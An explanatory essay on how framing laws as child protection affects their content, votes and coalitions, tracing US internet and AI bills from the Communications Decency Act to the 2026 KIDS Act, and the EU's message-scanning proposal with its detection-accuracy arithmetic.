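# How child-safety framing shapes the content and coalitions of AI regulation

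## What child-safety framing is and how its effects can be traced

Since the mid-1990s, legislators in the United States and Europe have cited child protection as the main reason for many internet laws and bills. Some allow or require companies to search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Others affect encryption, require websites to check visitors' ages, or make platforms liable for harm to young users. More recently, legislators have given the same reason for rules on AI chatbots and image generators. Child safety has also become part of the US dispute over whether states may regulate AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was negotiating in June 2026 to block state AI laws in exchange for passing several online-safety bills.

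Child-safety framing means presenting a policy mainly as protection for children, whatever else the policy does and whomever else it affects. A website's age check, for instance, also affects adults, because every visitor must be checked to determine who is a child. The term does not imply that the framing is misleading, since protecting children is sometimes all that a law does.

### Terms that recur in the laws

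Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos of the sexual abuse of children. A common way to find it is hash matching, in which a program reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint (a hash) and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. As *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains, services get these lists from clearing houses, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, because possessing the images is itself a crime in many countries. The fingerprints still match after resizing and similar small changes. Hash matching cannot detect images that nobody has listed yet, or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. For those, services need machine-learning classifiers, which can only estimate whether content is abusive. Both methods sometimes flag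 innocent material.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can unscramble it. ECLAG (2023), a coalition of child-protection groups, points out that with ordinary encryption the service also holds a key. With end-to-end encryption it doesn't, so it has no readable content to match against a list. Client-side scanning is the proposed way around this, in which software on the user's device checks the content before encryption or after decryption. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud, and later withdrew it.

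Whether client-side scanning leaves encryption intact depends on what people want encryption for. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) accepts that scanning does not technically break end-to-end encryption but argues that it still violates privacy. Abelson and colleagues call it bulk interception and add that only a policy decision prevents the list of targets from growing. Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) presents much the same techniques as compatible with encryption. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues against judging the scanner separately from the service around it.

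Voluntary scanning is scanning that the law permits and the provider chooses to do. A detection order is a binding instruction from an authority to search for CSAM or grooming. Scarsini (2026) traces how the European Union went from providers scanning voluntarily, through an interim regulation that permitted this, to a 2022 proposal for mandatory detection. Negotiators have since provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from that proposal, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

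Age assurance covers every method of establishing a user's age, including software that estimates it from a face or behaviour and checks of identity documents. A duty of care obliges a service to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to its users. The company chooses the steps, though a judge may later decide whether they were reasonable. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law without waiting for a regulator to act.

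In the United States, preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can override all state law on a subject, or it can set a minimum standard and let states go further, and much of the dispute is over which it should do. A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user, though each statute defines the category differently.

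### Frames, and coalitions of unlike interests

The idea of framing comes from research on communication. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that favours one account of it. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American news, which treated foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. In the child-safety frame for message scanning, the problem is roughly that abuse images circulate undetected, the cause is that services do not look for them, the moral judgement is that failing to look is shameful, and the remedy is a law requiring services to look.

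Frames can change opinion substantially. Entman recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when they described the same programme as one under which 400 would die. Entman also gives an example closer to privacy disputes, in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

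Opponents of a child-safety law use frames too. "Chat Control", the popular name for the EU proposal, emphasises surveillance and leaves out the abuse. Smith (2025), chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that compiles hash lists, complains in *Online child sexual abuse* that the slogan casts the proposal as an attack on democracy. Smith instead presents a choice between indifference and compassion, which makes it hard to oppose the proposal honourably. Fabiola Palomares, a children's rights campaigner who wants the regulation, told the German broadcaster DW that privacy against child protection was a false choice. Diego Naranjo, a digital-rights advocate who opposes scanning, has made the same complaint.

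Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. The experiments also concern audiences, and committee staff, lawyers and lobbyists come between a worried public and the wording of a law. A model from the economics of regulation is more useful for that stage. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) after noticing that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also favoured them because they shut legal competitors for a day.

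Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, one to supply the public justification and the other the money, and that the details of a rule usually win the bootleggers over. They wanted a ban on Sunday sales, for example, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined them. Yandle's favourite modern case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the requirement.

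The model fits too easily. Yandle remarked that, once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a benefit alone doesn't show that there was a bargain. A seller of age-checking software gains from a law that requires age checks, whether or not it did anything to help pass it. In a 2014 book, Yandle and the economist Adam Smith distinguished three cases: the two groups merely want the same rule, business pays the moral campaigners, or there are no such campaigners and business uses moral language itself. These distinctions matter a lot when the business is an AI company.

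### Harm, effectiveness and framing

Arguments over these laws often conflate claims that need quite different evidence. One is that online harms to children are real. Court cases, victims' testimony and the reports that services send to clearing houses all bear on this claim, and serious opponents of scanning do not deny it. The number of reports is a poor measure of the amount of abuse, however, since it rises when companies look harder. Another claim is that a given rule reduces those harms, which their severity does not establish. Testing this claim takes measurement before and after the rule, or at least a good account of how offenders will respond. Abelson and colleagues, for example, argue that knowledgeable people can evade both kinds of image scanning.

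Child-safety framing shapes a rule when presenting the rule as child protection changes what it says or who supports it. This can be true whether the law works or fails. The framing may help a sound measure pass despite opposition from an industry that would otherwise have blocked it, or it may help an unrelated clause pass along with that measure. Such an effect also doesn't show whether the rule's supporters are sincere. A senator can sincerely want to protect children while voting for a text that also suits a company, and the company's staff may be sincere too.

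### What the records can show

Directly testing whether child-safety framing changed a law would require comparing that law with the one the same legislature would have passed if its sponsors had argued on other grounds, such as consumer protection. That alternative law doesn't exist, so the evidence is indirect.

Successive drafts of a bill come closest to a direct record of the framing's effects. Within one week in June 2026, the managers of the KIDS Act, a package of children's online-safety bills in the US House of Representatives, rewrote it twice. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the new text, among other changes, allowed stricter state laws and dropped a provision that the bill should not be read as requiring weaker encryption. Comparing drafts shows exactly which words changed and when, but not why. Deleting the encryption provision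 does not require anyone to weaken encryption, and the negotiators may have dropped it to win a vote, to please an agency or because a lawyer thought it redundant.

Recorded votes show which side legislators publicly took, but they are much weaker evidence of why, especially when a bill covers many subjects. The KIDS Act began as 12 bills, and *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls it a "disjointed package". The House passed it by 267 to 117 under a procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes and allows no floor amendments, so members who liked only the chatbot provisions could vote only on the whole package. Unanimous votes are even less informative because there are no dissenters to compare with the supporters, as when a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026 (Hagen,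 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

Yandle advised reading the exemptions. He treated lighter rules for existing firms than for new ones, or a requirement to use one particular technology, as clues that somebody stands to profit. An exemption shows whom a rule spares, but not who asked for it. For example, the European Union's current rules on voluntary scanning exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Lobbying by the apps' owners could explain this exemption, but so could pressure from privacy campaigners or the services' inability to read the messages.

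Lobbying and campaign-finance filings show which interested parties spend money and how much. A federal lobbying report in the United States lists the client, the amount for the quarter and the bills concerned. It need not state whether the client supported or opposed the bills, or which sentence the lobbyist wanted changed. Campaign-finance records show who gave how much to which candidate or committee, though nonprofit groups that spend money on politics can often withhold their donors' names. Donations can win politicians' agreement, but donors also like to support politicians who already agree with them.

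Lists of signatories on open letters and statements of support are the best evidence of who publicly belongs to a coalition, and over several years they show which groups repeatedly appear together. But they can mislead readers about why groups take the same side. A list of the KIDS Act's critics, for example, would include both the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. At a briefing the Center organised, the law professor Mary Graw Leary attacked the bill as a shield for social media companies, while the Foundation attacked it for giving officials too much power over the internet.

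Comparing similar measures that politicians have defended on other grounds comes closer to an experiment. *The Encryption Debate in the European Union* (Koomen, 2021) describes one such case. In 2016, after terrorist attacks, European governments named encryption as an obstacle to the police and demanded a common solution. The EU answered in 2017 with studies and training. Once child abuse became the leading argument, the responsible commissioner spoke about encryption much as the ministers had in 2016, but this time the European Commission examined ways of detecting abuse images in encrypted messages and began to prepare permanent legislation. The wish to get round encryption was therefore older than the child-safety argument, but the remedy became more specific and ambitious when that argument took over. This change may have other causes. In 2019 Facebook announced that it would encrypt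 its messaging services, and a new Commission took office. Abuse images also suit automatic matching better than terrorist content does, because their illegality is seldom in doubt.

One can also compare bills that share the frame but differ in their text. The House and Senate bills of 2026 both promise to protect children online, but the House package omits the duty of care that senators call essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The frame alone therefore cannot explain why a bill includes or omits a clause. The case for an effect is strongest when several records together show that a clause entered a draft soon after a company lobbied on the bill, that the clause benefits that company, and that an earlier bill based on a different argument lacked it.

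### Landmarks, 1996 to 2026

- February 1996: The US Communications Decency Act makes it a crime to send indecent material to minors online; the Supreme Court strikes down that part in 1997.
- October 1998: The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13.
- April 2018: The US law known as FOSTA narrows websites' legal immunity in cases of sex trafficking.
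- July 2021: The EU's interim regulation gives voluntary scanning of messages a temporary legal basis.
- May 2022: The European Commission proposes detection orders, including for encrypted services.
- October 2023: Britain's Online Safety Act becomes law.
- May 2025: The US Take It Down Act bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones.
- October 2025: California enacts SB 243, which sets safety duties for companion chatbots.
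- June 2026: The US House passes the KIDS Act.
- July 2026: The EU renews the legal basis for voluntary scanning until April 2028.
- August 2026: The US Senate Commerce Committee approves the Kids Online Safety Act.

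## Why child-protection bills pass by large margins

Bills that sponsors present as child protection often meet almost no recorded opposition. The US Senate passed FOSTA, the 2018 law on websites and sex trafficking, by 97 to 2, and the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 by 91 to 3. In 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. Public support explains part of these margins, as does how sponsors present the bills and how leaders bring them to a vote.

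### From one child's case to a recorded vote

Campaigns for these laws often start with the story of a single child. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 they had just earned. People who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the story's effect. Donating a few dollars is very different from voting on a criminal law, but members of Congress plainly value such stories. In 1996 they named a law on released sex offenders after Megan Kanka, a murdered seven-year-old, and the House passed it by 418 to 0.

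Parents testify for these bills at committee hearings. After a mother has described how her daughter died, legislators find it hard to listen to a lawyer object to the definition of "facilitate," even if the objection is good.

A recorded vote makes it politically risky to oppose a child-protection bill. Supporters can cite the bill's title, but opponents have to explain their objection to a definition or a precedent, perhaps to voters who first hear of the vote from a rival's advertisement. Legislators with doubts therefore look for alternatives to voting no, such as requesting a study, amending the bill or quietly delaying it in committee.

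Fast-track procedures can make it harder to amend or debate a bill. The House often uses the procedure it used for the KIDS Act, which requires a two-thirds vote and allows no floor amendments. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a roll call, so a senator who wants a debate must object and take the blame alone. But leaders choose these procedures for bills they already expect to pass easily, so their use is a sign of broad support as well as a cause of it. Sponsors can also attach a disputed clause to a bill that most members want for other reasons. Congress's first attempt to keep children from seeing indecent material on the internet became law this way.

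### The Communications Decency Act, 1995–1997

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995. According to the Computing Research Association, the Senate Commerce Committee added a version to a bill rewriting US telecommunications law, without hearings and with little discussion, because members were concentrating on the rest of the complex bill. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the measure would punish those who originated public online material that was "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, or indecent", terms the measure did not define.

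Exon and Dan Coats, a Republican from Indiana, then narrowed the text. Their version banned obscene material for everyone, but indecent material only where people under 18 could access it. In 1989 the Supreme Court had held, in a case about telephone sex lines, that adults have a right to indecent speech but that Congress may restrict it narrowly to protect children. Child protection was therefore Exon's best legal argument as well as a political one, and relying on it largely turned a general decency measure into a law about minors.

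The new text also spared companies that only connected customers to the internet. Large online services had lobbied for such defences, according to a magazine article in the Congressional Record's *Telecommunications Competition and Deregulation Act* (1995). Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who led the opposition, put the article into the record of the Senate debate on 14 June. That record also contains letters supporting the amendment from the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group; Enough is Enough, an anti-pornography campaign; and a senior vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who recommended it as good for both children's lives and business productivity. This is close to the coalition that Yandle described, though the letters do not show that the groups had made a bargain.

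Exon brought a "blue book" of pornographic pictures, copied from the internet the week before, to the debate and invited senators to look at it before they voted. Leahy began by agreeing that nobody wanted children to see such things, and spoke as a parent of three. His alternative would have required the Justice Department to study the existing laws and propose new ones, which Congress would consider on a fast schedule. Joe Biden supported the study and predicted years of litigation over Exon's text, since a ban on telephone pornography for minors had taken ten years to survive in court. The Justice Department also wanted a review first. It had not seen the Exon–Coats text until that day, and it warned that defences in Exon's previous draft would make it harder to prosecute services that knowingly profited from child pornography.

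Exon and Coats offered their text as a replacement for Leahy's proposed study, so senators could keep the study only by voting against a measure to protect children. The Senate approved the replacement 84 to 16. Even after losing, Leahy felt he had to say for the record that nobody in the Senate favoured giving pornography to children.

Some of the evidence for the measure did not support it well. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Modern Anxiety* (1995) traced Congress's new interest to two cases in which someone had lured teenagers from home through chat lines, which is a different danger from indecent pictures. It called the provision "politically seductive" and doubted that it would work. Twelve days after the vote, Republican senator Charles Grassley urged colleagues in the Congressional Record (1995) to seriously consider a Carnegie Mellon study of online pornography. Critics soon discredited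 the study's headline claims, pointing out that most of its data came from adult bulletin boards that charged for access.

In the House, Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed shielding online services from liability for what their users posted and for removing offensive material. According to Cox, the two wrote the proposal as a rebuke to Exon (Above the Law, *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong*, 2020). The House adopted it by 420 to 4, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Its title, the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, also appealed to concern for children. That concern produced large majorities for two nearly opposite remedies within two months.

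Negotiators for the two chambers put both Exon's decency clause and Section 230 into the final bill "for political reasons", according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*. The House negotiators chose Exon's word "indecent" over the narrower "harmful to minors" by 17 votes to 16. On the floor, members could only accept or reject the whole telecommunications bill, so its passage by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate is almost no evidence of support for the decency clause. Leahy voted against it as overly broad, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

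In Reno v. ACLU, the Supreme Court (1997) struck down the Communications Decency Act's bans on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven justices, and the other two would have kept part of the bans. Congress had not defined "indecent." People who posted to an open forum had no way to keep minors out, and most noncommercial speakers could not afford to check ages, so obeying the law meant withholding lawful speech from adults too. The government had not proved that less restrictive means, such as filtering software for parents, would be less effective. The Court also noted that Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the Act's special problems, so the haste that helped the bill pass also weakened its legal defense.

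Cannon (1996) had already argued in *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act* that the law's history showed it was unconstitutional and ineffective. Exon replied that the internet was a new medium whose architecture could change to allow age checks. The ruling left in place the ban on obscenity and Cox and Wyden's clause, now Section 230, which nobody had challenged in the case.

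### FOSTA-SESTA, 2017–2021

Twenty years later, a Senate bill targeted Section 230 itself. Backpage, a classified-advertising site, carried ads for prostitution, including some that offered children, and courts had ruled that Section 230 barred victims from suing it. In September 2017, Yvonne Ambrose told the Senate Commerce Committee about the murder of her 16-year-old daughter, Desiree Robinson, whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage. Senator John McCain, a co-sponsor of the bill, wanted to punish companies for violating the rights of "the most innocent among us", as quoted in The New Republic.

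The Senate bill, SESTA, let victims sue websites, and states prosecute them, over sex trafficking. The House bill, FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Large internet companies resisted SESTA until November 2017, when their trade association endorsed a narrower draft. In February 2018 the House voted 308 to 107 to add the Senate's text to its own bill, then passed the combined bill by 388 to 25. Around 80 members therefore voted against adding the text and then for the bill containing it. Some may have preferred the combined bill to no law, but the shift would also be expected if members thought a final vote against the bill was too politically risky.

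The Justice Department supported the bill's aim but warned that part of the text would require prosecutors to prove more. Above the Law's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230 New GAO Report Points Out* (2021) quotes an opponent's Senate speech saying that the bill would drive traffickers to the dark web. The Senate passed the House text unchanged.

The new offence also covers websites that promote prostitution by consenting adults. Prosecutors do not have to prove trafficking for the basic offence, or for the aggravated form if the site promoted the prostitution of five or more people. The aggravated form carries up to 25 years in prison.

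*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report Congress requested from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered the lawsuits and compensation that followed FOSTA. It found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the law's aggravated offence, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide, who later pleaded guilty. They had also charged a defendant with the basic offence in 2019, but the judge acquitted him or her on that count. No court had ordered restitution or awarded damages under the new section. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the main argument for the law, five days before FOSTA's enactment and charged the people behind it under older statutes. Prosecutors told GAO that racketeering and money-laundering charges had worked well, and that the new offence could apply only to conduct after the law's enactment. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points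 out that five of the next six federal prosecutions of such platforms included no FOSTA charge.

Although the law led to few prosecutions, it may have caused websites to change their behaviour to avoid them. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote. GAO found that many operators moved their sites overseas and that the market fragmented, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. But GAO attributed these changes to the seizure of Backpage as well as to the law, and the two came so close together that their effects are almost impossible to separate.

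The same difficulty affects the evidence on sex workers. Critics cited in Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021) said FOSTA was inadvertently harming them. In 2020 Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and allies, published a survey of 98 people who sold sex online. Nearly three-quarters said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited through its own networks, so the percentages can't be generalized to all sex workers. No sex worker testified at the 2017 Senate hearing. FOSTA has survived in court, unlike the decency provisions of 1996. A federal appeals court interpreted it narrowly and upheld it in 2023.

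### How far the public agrees

Legislators may also vote for these bills because their voters want them to. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,062 adults from an online panel, balanced to resemble the German population in age, gender and state. Each participant read six of eight scenarios in which pre-installed software searched their data and triggered an investigation if it found something suspicious. The scenarios varied in what the software searched (images or text messages), where it searched (on the device or in cloud storage) and who investigated (the police or a private company). For each scenario, participants used a five-point scale to rate their approval of using the software against each of five crimes.

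Averaged across the scenarios, 65.2 percent of participants approved of scanning to combat child abuse, compared with 61.2 percent for terrorism, 50.7 percent for drug trafficking, 38.0 percent for tax evasion and 33.3 percent for drug use. Participants preferred the police, rather than a company, to investigate. They hardly distinguished between scanning a device and scanning cloud storage, although the security researchers who oppose client-side scanning treat that difference as fundamental. Of the 848 people who accepted scanning in at least one case, 54.6 percent were still worried or somewhat worried about misuse.

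The survey also tested whether arguments changed support for scanning. Before the scenarios, one group read that scanning could solve or prevent serious crimes such as child abuse, another read that critics considered it mass surveillance, and a control group read only a neutral description. Average approval across all crimes was 50, 48 and 51 percent respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Naming a different crime could nearly double support, while a short argument for or against scanning had almost no effect. This suggests that a measure's stated purpose influences support more than arguments do, although longer or more emotional arguments might have worked better.

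The results are also evidence against the idea that child protection is uniquely persuasive, since terrorism came within four points of it. Yet the European Commission proposed mandatory scanning only for child abuse. If Germans' views are typical, public opinion alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Participants rated all five crimes together, which may have exaggerated the differences between them, and the panel had too few people over 80.

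In 2021 ECPAT, an organisation that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed people in eight European countries and found that 68 percent supported laws against online child sexual abuse material even if they lost some privacy. Most respondents also thought they had little privacy online, and ECPAT suggested that the public might therefore not share the concern of the laws' opponents for protecting it. Geierhaas and colleagues also found that people thought they had little privacy, but rejected ECPAT's inference because surveillance can still make a bad situation worse.

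In a 2025 Gallup survey with no questions about children, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A poll in which parents support limits on chatbots for minors therefore shows little about the effect of child-safety framing unless pollsters also ask about the same limits for adults.

### Failures, and AI bills with other arguments

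Several of the bills below failed despite their child-safety framing. The last three concern AI but rest mainly on arguments other than child safety. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. SB 53, its milder successor, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar.

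| Bill | Main argument | Selected votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act (1996) | Children | Senate amendment 84–16 | Supreme Court struck down the indecency bans |
| Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Children | Part of a large spending bill | Courts blocked it permanently |
| FOSTA (2018) | Children and trafficking victims | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | In force |
| EARN IT Act (2020) | Children | Senate committee 22–0 | No floor vote |
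| California Age-Appropriate Design Code (2022) | Children | State Senate 33–0 | Federal judge blocked it in 2023 |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Children | Senate 91–3 | No House floor vote |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Children and other victims of intimate images | House 409–2, Senate without a roll call | Became law |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Children and other vulnerable users | State Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | Governor signed |
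| California AB 1064 (2025) | Children | Passed both houses | Governor vetoed |
| KIDS Act (2026) | Children | House 267–117 | Senate committee approved a different bill |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | State Senate 32–1, then 30–9; Assembly 48–16 | Governor vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk and transparency | State Senate 29–8 | Governor signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | State Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Governor signed an amended version |

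The table lists well-known bills from different legislatures and years. Most bills never reach a floor vote, so it cannot show how often child-protection bills succeed or how many votes the framing adds. It can only refute simple claims, such as the claim that near-unanimity depends on an appeal to children. The first California vote on SB 1047, which did not rely on such an appeal, was 32 to 1.

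The closest comparison is between SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier AI models. The same California senators voted on both in September 2025, and SB 53 received five more votes against it. That small difference could reflect the cost of the rules to industry rather than the argument for them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills. He had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, the year before, and he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill for minors, on the day he signed SB 243. In both areas, he vetoed the bill that placed heavier duties on companies, whether or not its sponsors argued mainly about children.

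A large majority in Congress also did not guarantee that a bill would become law. The Kids Online Safety Act failed in 2024 because House leaders did not schedule a vote, and the EARN IT Act never reached the Senate floor after its unanimous committee vote. Keeping such a bill off the calendar is much less risky for a politician than voting against it, because few voters notice who kept it off. Federal judges, who do not face voters, stopped three of the laws in the table.

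The KIDS Act drew an unusually high 117 votes against it, while only two members of the same chamber had opposed the Take It Down Act a year earlier. Critics of the KIDS Act included child-protection campaigners, so members who voted no could say that they too were protecting children.

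## Scanning private messages: the European Union's child sexual abuse regulation

More than four years after the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, the EU has not adopted it. The proposal has never had the near-unanimous support that such measures often get in the US Congress. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states vote, must agree on the text. Much of the bargaining happens in closed meetings, where officials can object to a clause long before anyone has to vote publicly on a child-protection law.

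Companies were scanning messages well before the proposal. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to apply to online messaging, and the scanning lost its legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Over the next few months the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, received 58 percent fewer reports concerning the EU. The interim regulation of July 2021 restored the legal basis through a temporary exception.

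### How a detection order would have worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would require every company that hosts content or carries messages in the EU to first assess the risk of its service being used to share child sexual abuse material or groom children (Pingen, 2022). The company would then have to reduce that risk, for example by making it harder for strangers to contact children, and report to an authority in the country where it is based.

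If the authority still saw a significant risk, it could seek a detection order. It would send the company a draft, and the company would respond with a plan for carrying out the order. A new agency, the EU Centre, would give an opinion on the request. A court or an independent administrative body would then decide whether the benefits outweighed the harm to users' rights. An order could last up to two years for images and up to one year for grooming.

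Terre des Hommes, a children's rights organisation, defends this lengthy process as a safeguard for fundamental rights. But the process examined the service, not its individual users. Once an order took effect, software would search the messages of everyone on the service, or on the part the order covered, including people under no suspicion.

The company could choose its own detection software or use software that the EU Centre supplied free of charge. Either way, it would rely on the Centre's databases, which would include hashes of known images, and would report every suspected case to the Centre. Staff there would discard plainly unfounded reports and pass the others to Europol and national police forces. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

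The proposal did not exempt end-to-end encrypted services. In practice, an order to WhatsApp would have required it either to scan messages on users' devices (client-side scanning), which many security engineers regard as a danger to every user's device, or to remove the encryption.

### Known images, new images and grooming

The proposal covered searches for known images, new images and grooming, which differ greatly in difficulty. Hash matching is enough to find known images. For new images, a classifier must judge whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child, which even experts can find hard when the person is 17. Grooming is harder still to detect because the same words may be innocent from a classmate and criminal from an adult of 40.

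The Commission recognised some of this. For most services, an authority could seek an order for new images only after an order for known images had produced a significant number of reports. Grooming orders would apply only to conversations that involved a child, so a service under such an order would first have to work out which of its users were children.

Detecting new images is also statistically difficult because CSAM is a tiny share of what people send. Suppose, for illustration, that users of a service send a billion images a day and that one in a million, or 1,000, is illegal. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them flags 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legal images, it adds about a million false flags, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Catching every illegal image would add only 100 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier's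 false-flag rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

High accuracy figures can therefore mislead. The Commission's impact assessment reported that a classifier made by Thorn, an American nonprofit, could find 80 percent of the CSAM in a test collection with 99.9 percent precision, meaning that 99.9 percent of the images it flagged were CSAM. Precision depends on how much of the collection is illegal. If half the test collection was illegal, the classifier would flag about 0.08 percent of legal images. At those rates, it would produce 800 correct flags a day and about 800,000 false ones in the example above.

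Hash matching does far better on this measure. A common estimate for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hashing program, is one false match in 50 billion images. At that rate, the imaginary service would get one about every 50 days. Researchers who oppose scanning dispute such estimates. Their latest open letter, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), calls this kind of hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". They are partly concerned about deliberate attacks, which an estimate based on ordinary photographs does not cover. Someone who can construct a harmless-looking picture that matches a listed hash could use it to incriminate the recipient.

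Companies today rely heavily on hash matching, and employees review many flagged images before reporting them, whereas the example assumes fully automatic scanning of every image. The results are much better than one in 1,100, though still far from perfect. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports in 2024, most of them through the American clearing house, and judged about half to be criminally relevant under German law. Some of the other half showed material that is legal in Germany, so not all of them were software errors.

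Human review also has drawbacks, because a stranger has to look at private pictures and some mistakes still get through. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him but Google had refused to restore his account.

### The campaigners and the scientists

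Child-protection groups argue that the difficult searches are also the most valuable. A new image may show a child whom someone is still abusing, while a known one may be decades old. Detecting grooming could stop the abuse before it starts. In an open letter, *CSAM and grooming must be legislated*, the children's rights network Eurochild and 47 other organisations asked the Parliament's civil liberties committee for a law that covered both. A report from a messaging service is also often the first sign police have of the crime, so a law that allowed searches only of suspects' messages would miss many cases.

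The groups have since adapted their demands to what the governments would accept. In February 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) joined 108 others in asking for an "ambitious" regulation (*IWF urges EU leaders to act now on child sexual abuse*, 2026). By April the IWF (2026) was concentrating on a secure legal basis for voluntary scanning, without which, it said, "effective protection cannot be sustained". Smith, its chief executive, had already described the EU as hamstrung in dealing with child sexual abuse.

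The scientists' first letter, in July 2023, had more than 300 signatories, according to *Open letter* (2023) from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. The letter warned that large-scale scanning would discourage people from communicating freely. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, replied that the text did not impose any particular technology. Critics responded in Euronews (2023) that obeying the law would still require one, that no existing technology could reliably detect new images or grooming, and that scientists did not expect reliable detection to be feasible for decades. That forecast is the weakest part of their case, because image recognition has improved quickly since then. The argument about rare events holds unless error rates fall to the very low levels in the example.

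Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers had circulated images of them, also answered the 2023 letter. In *We Are Those Children*, they objected that the scientists appeared not to have consulted survivors. Every new viewing of the images harms the people in them, and a calculation that counts only false flags omits that harm. Their reply does not change the software's accuracy, but accuracy alone cannot settle how many false flags a society should accept to find one abused child, and cryptographers have no special authority on that question.

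New letters followed as the governments revised the text. One in September 2025 had nearly 500 signatories from 34 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. It responded to a draft that had dropped the scanning of text and audio but kept it for images and web links. The signatories still thought it impossible to detect known or new CSAM with acceptable accuracy among hundreds of millions of users, according to a passage reproduced in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*.

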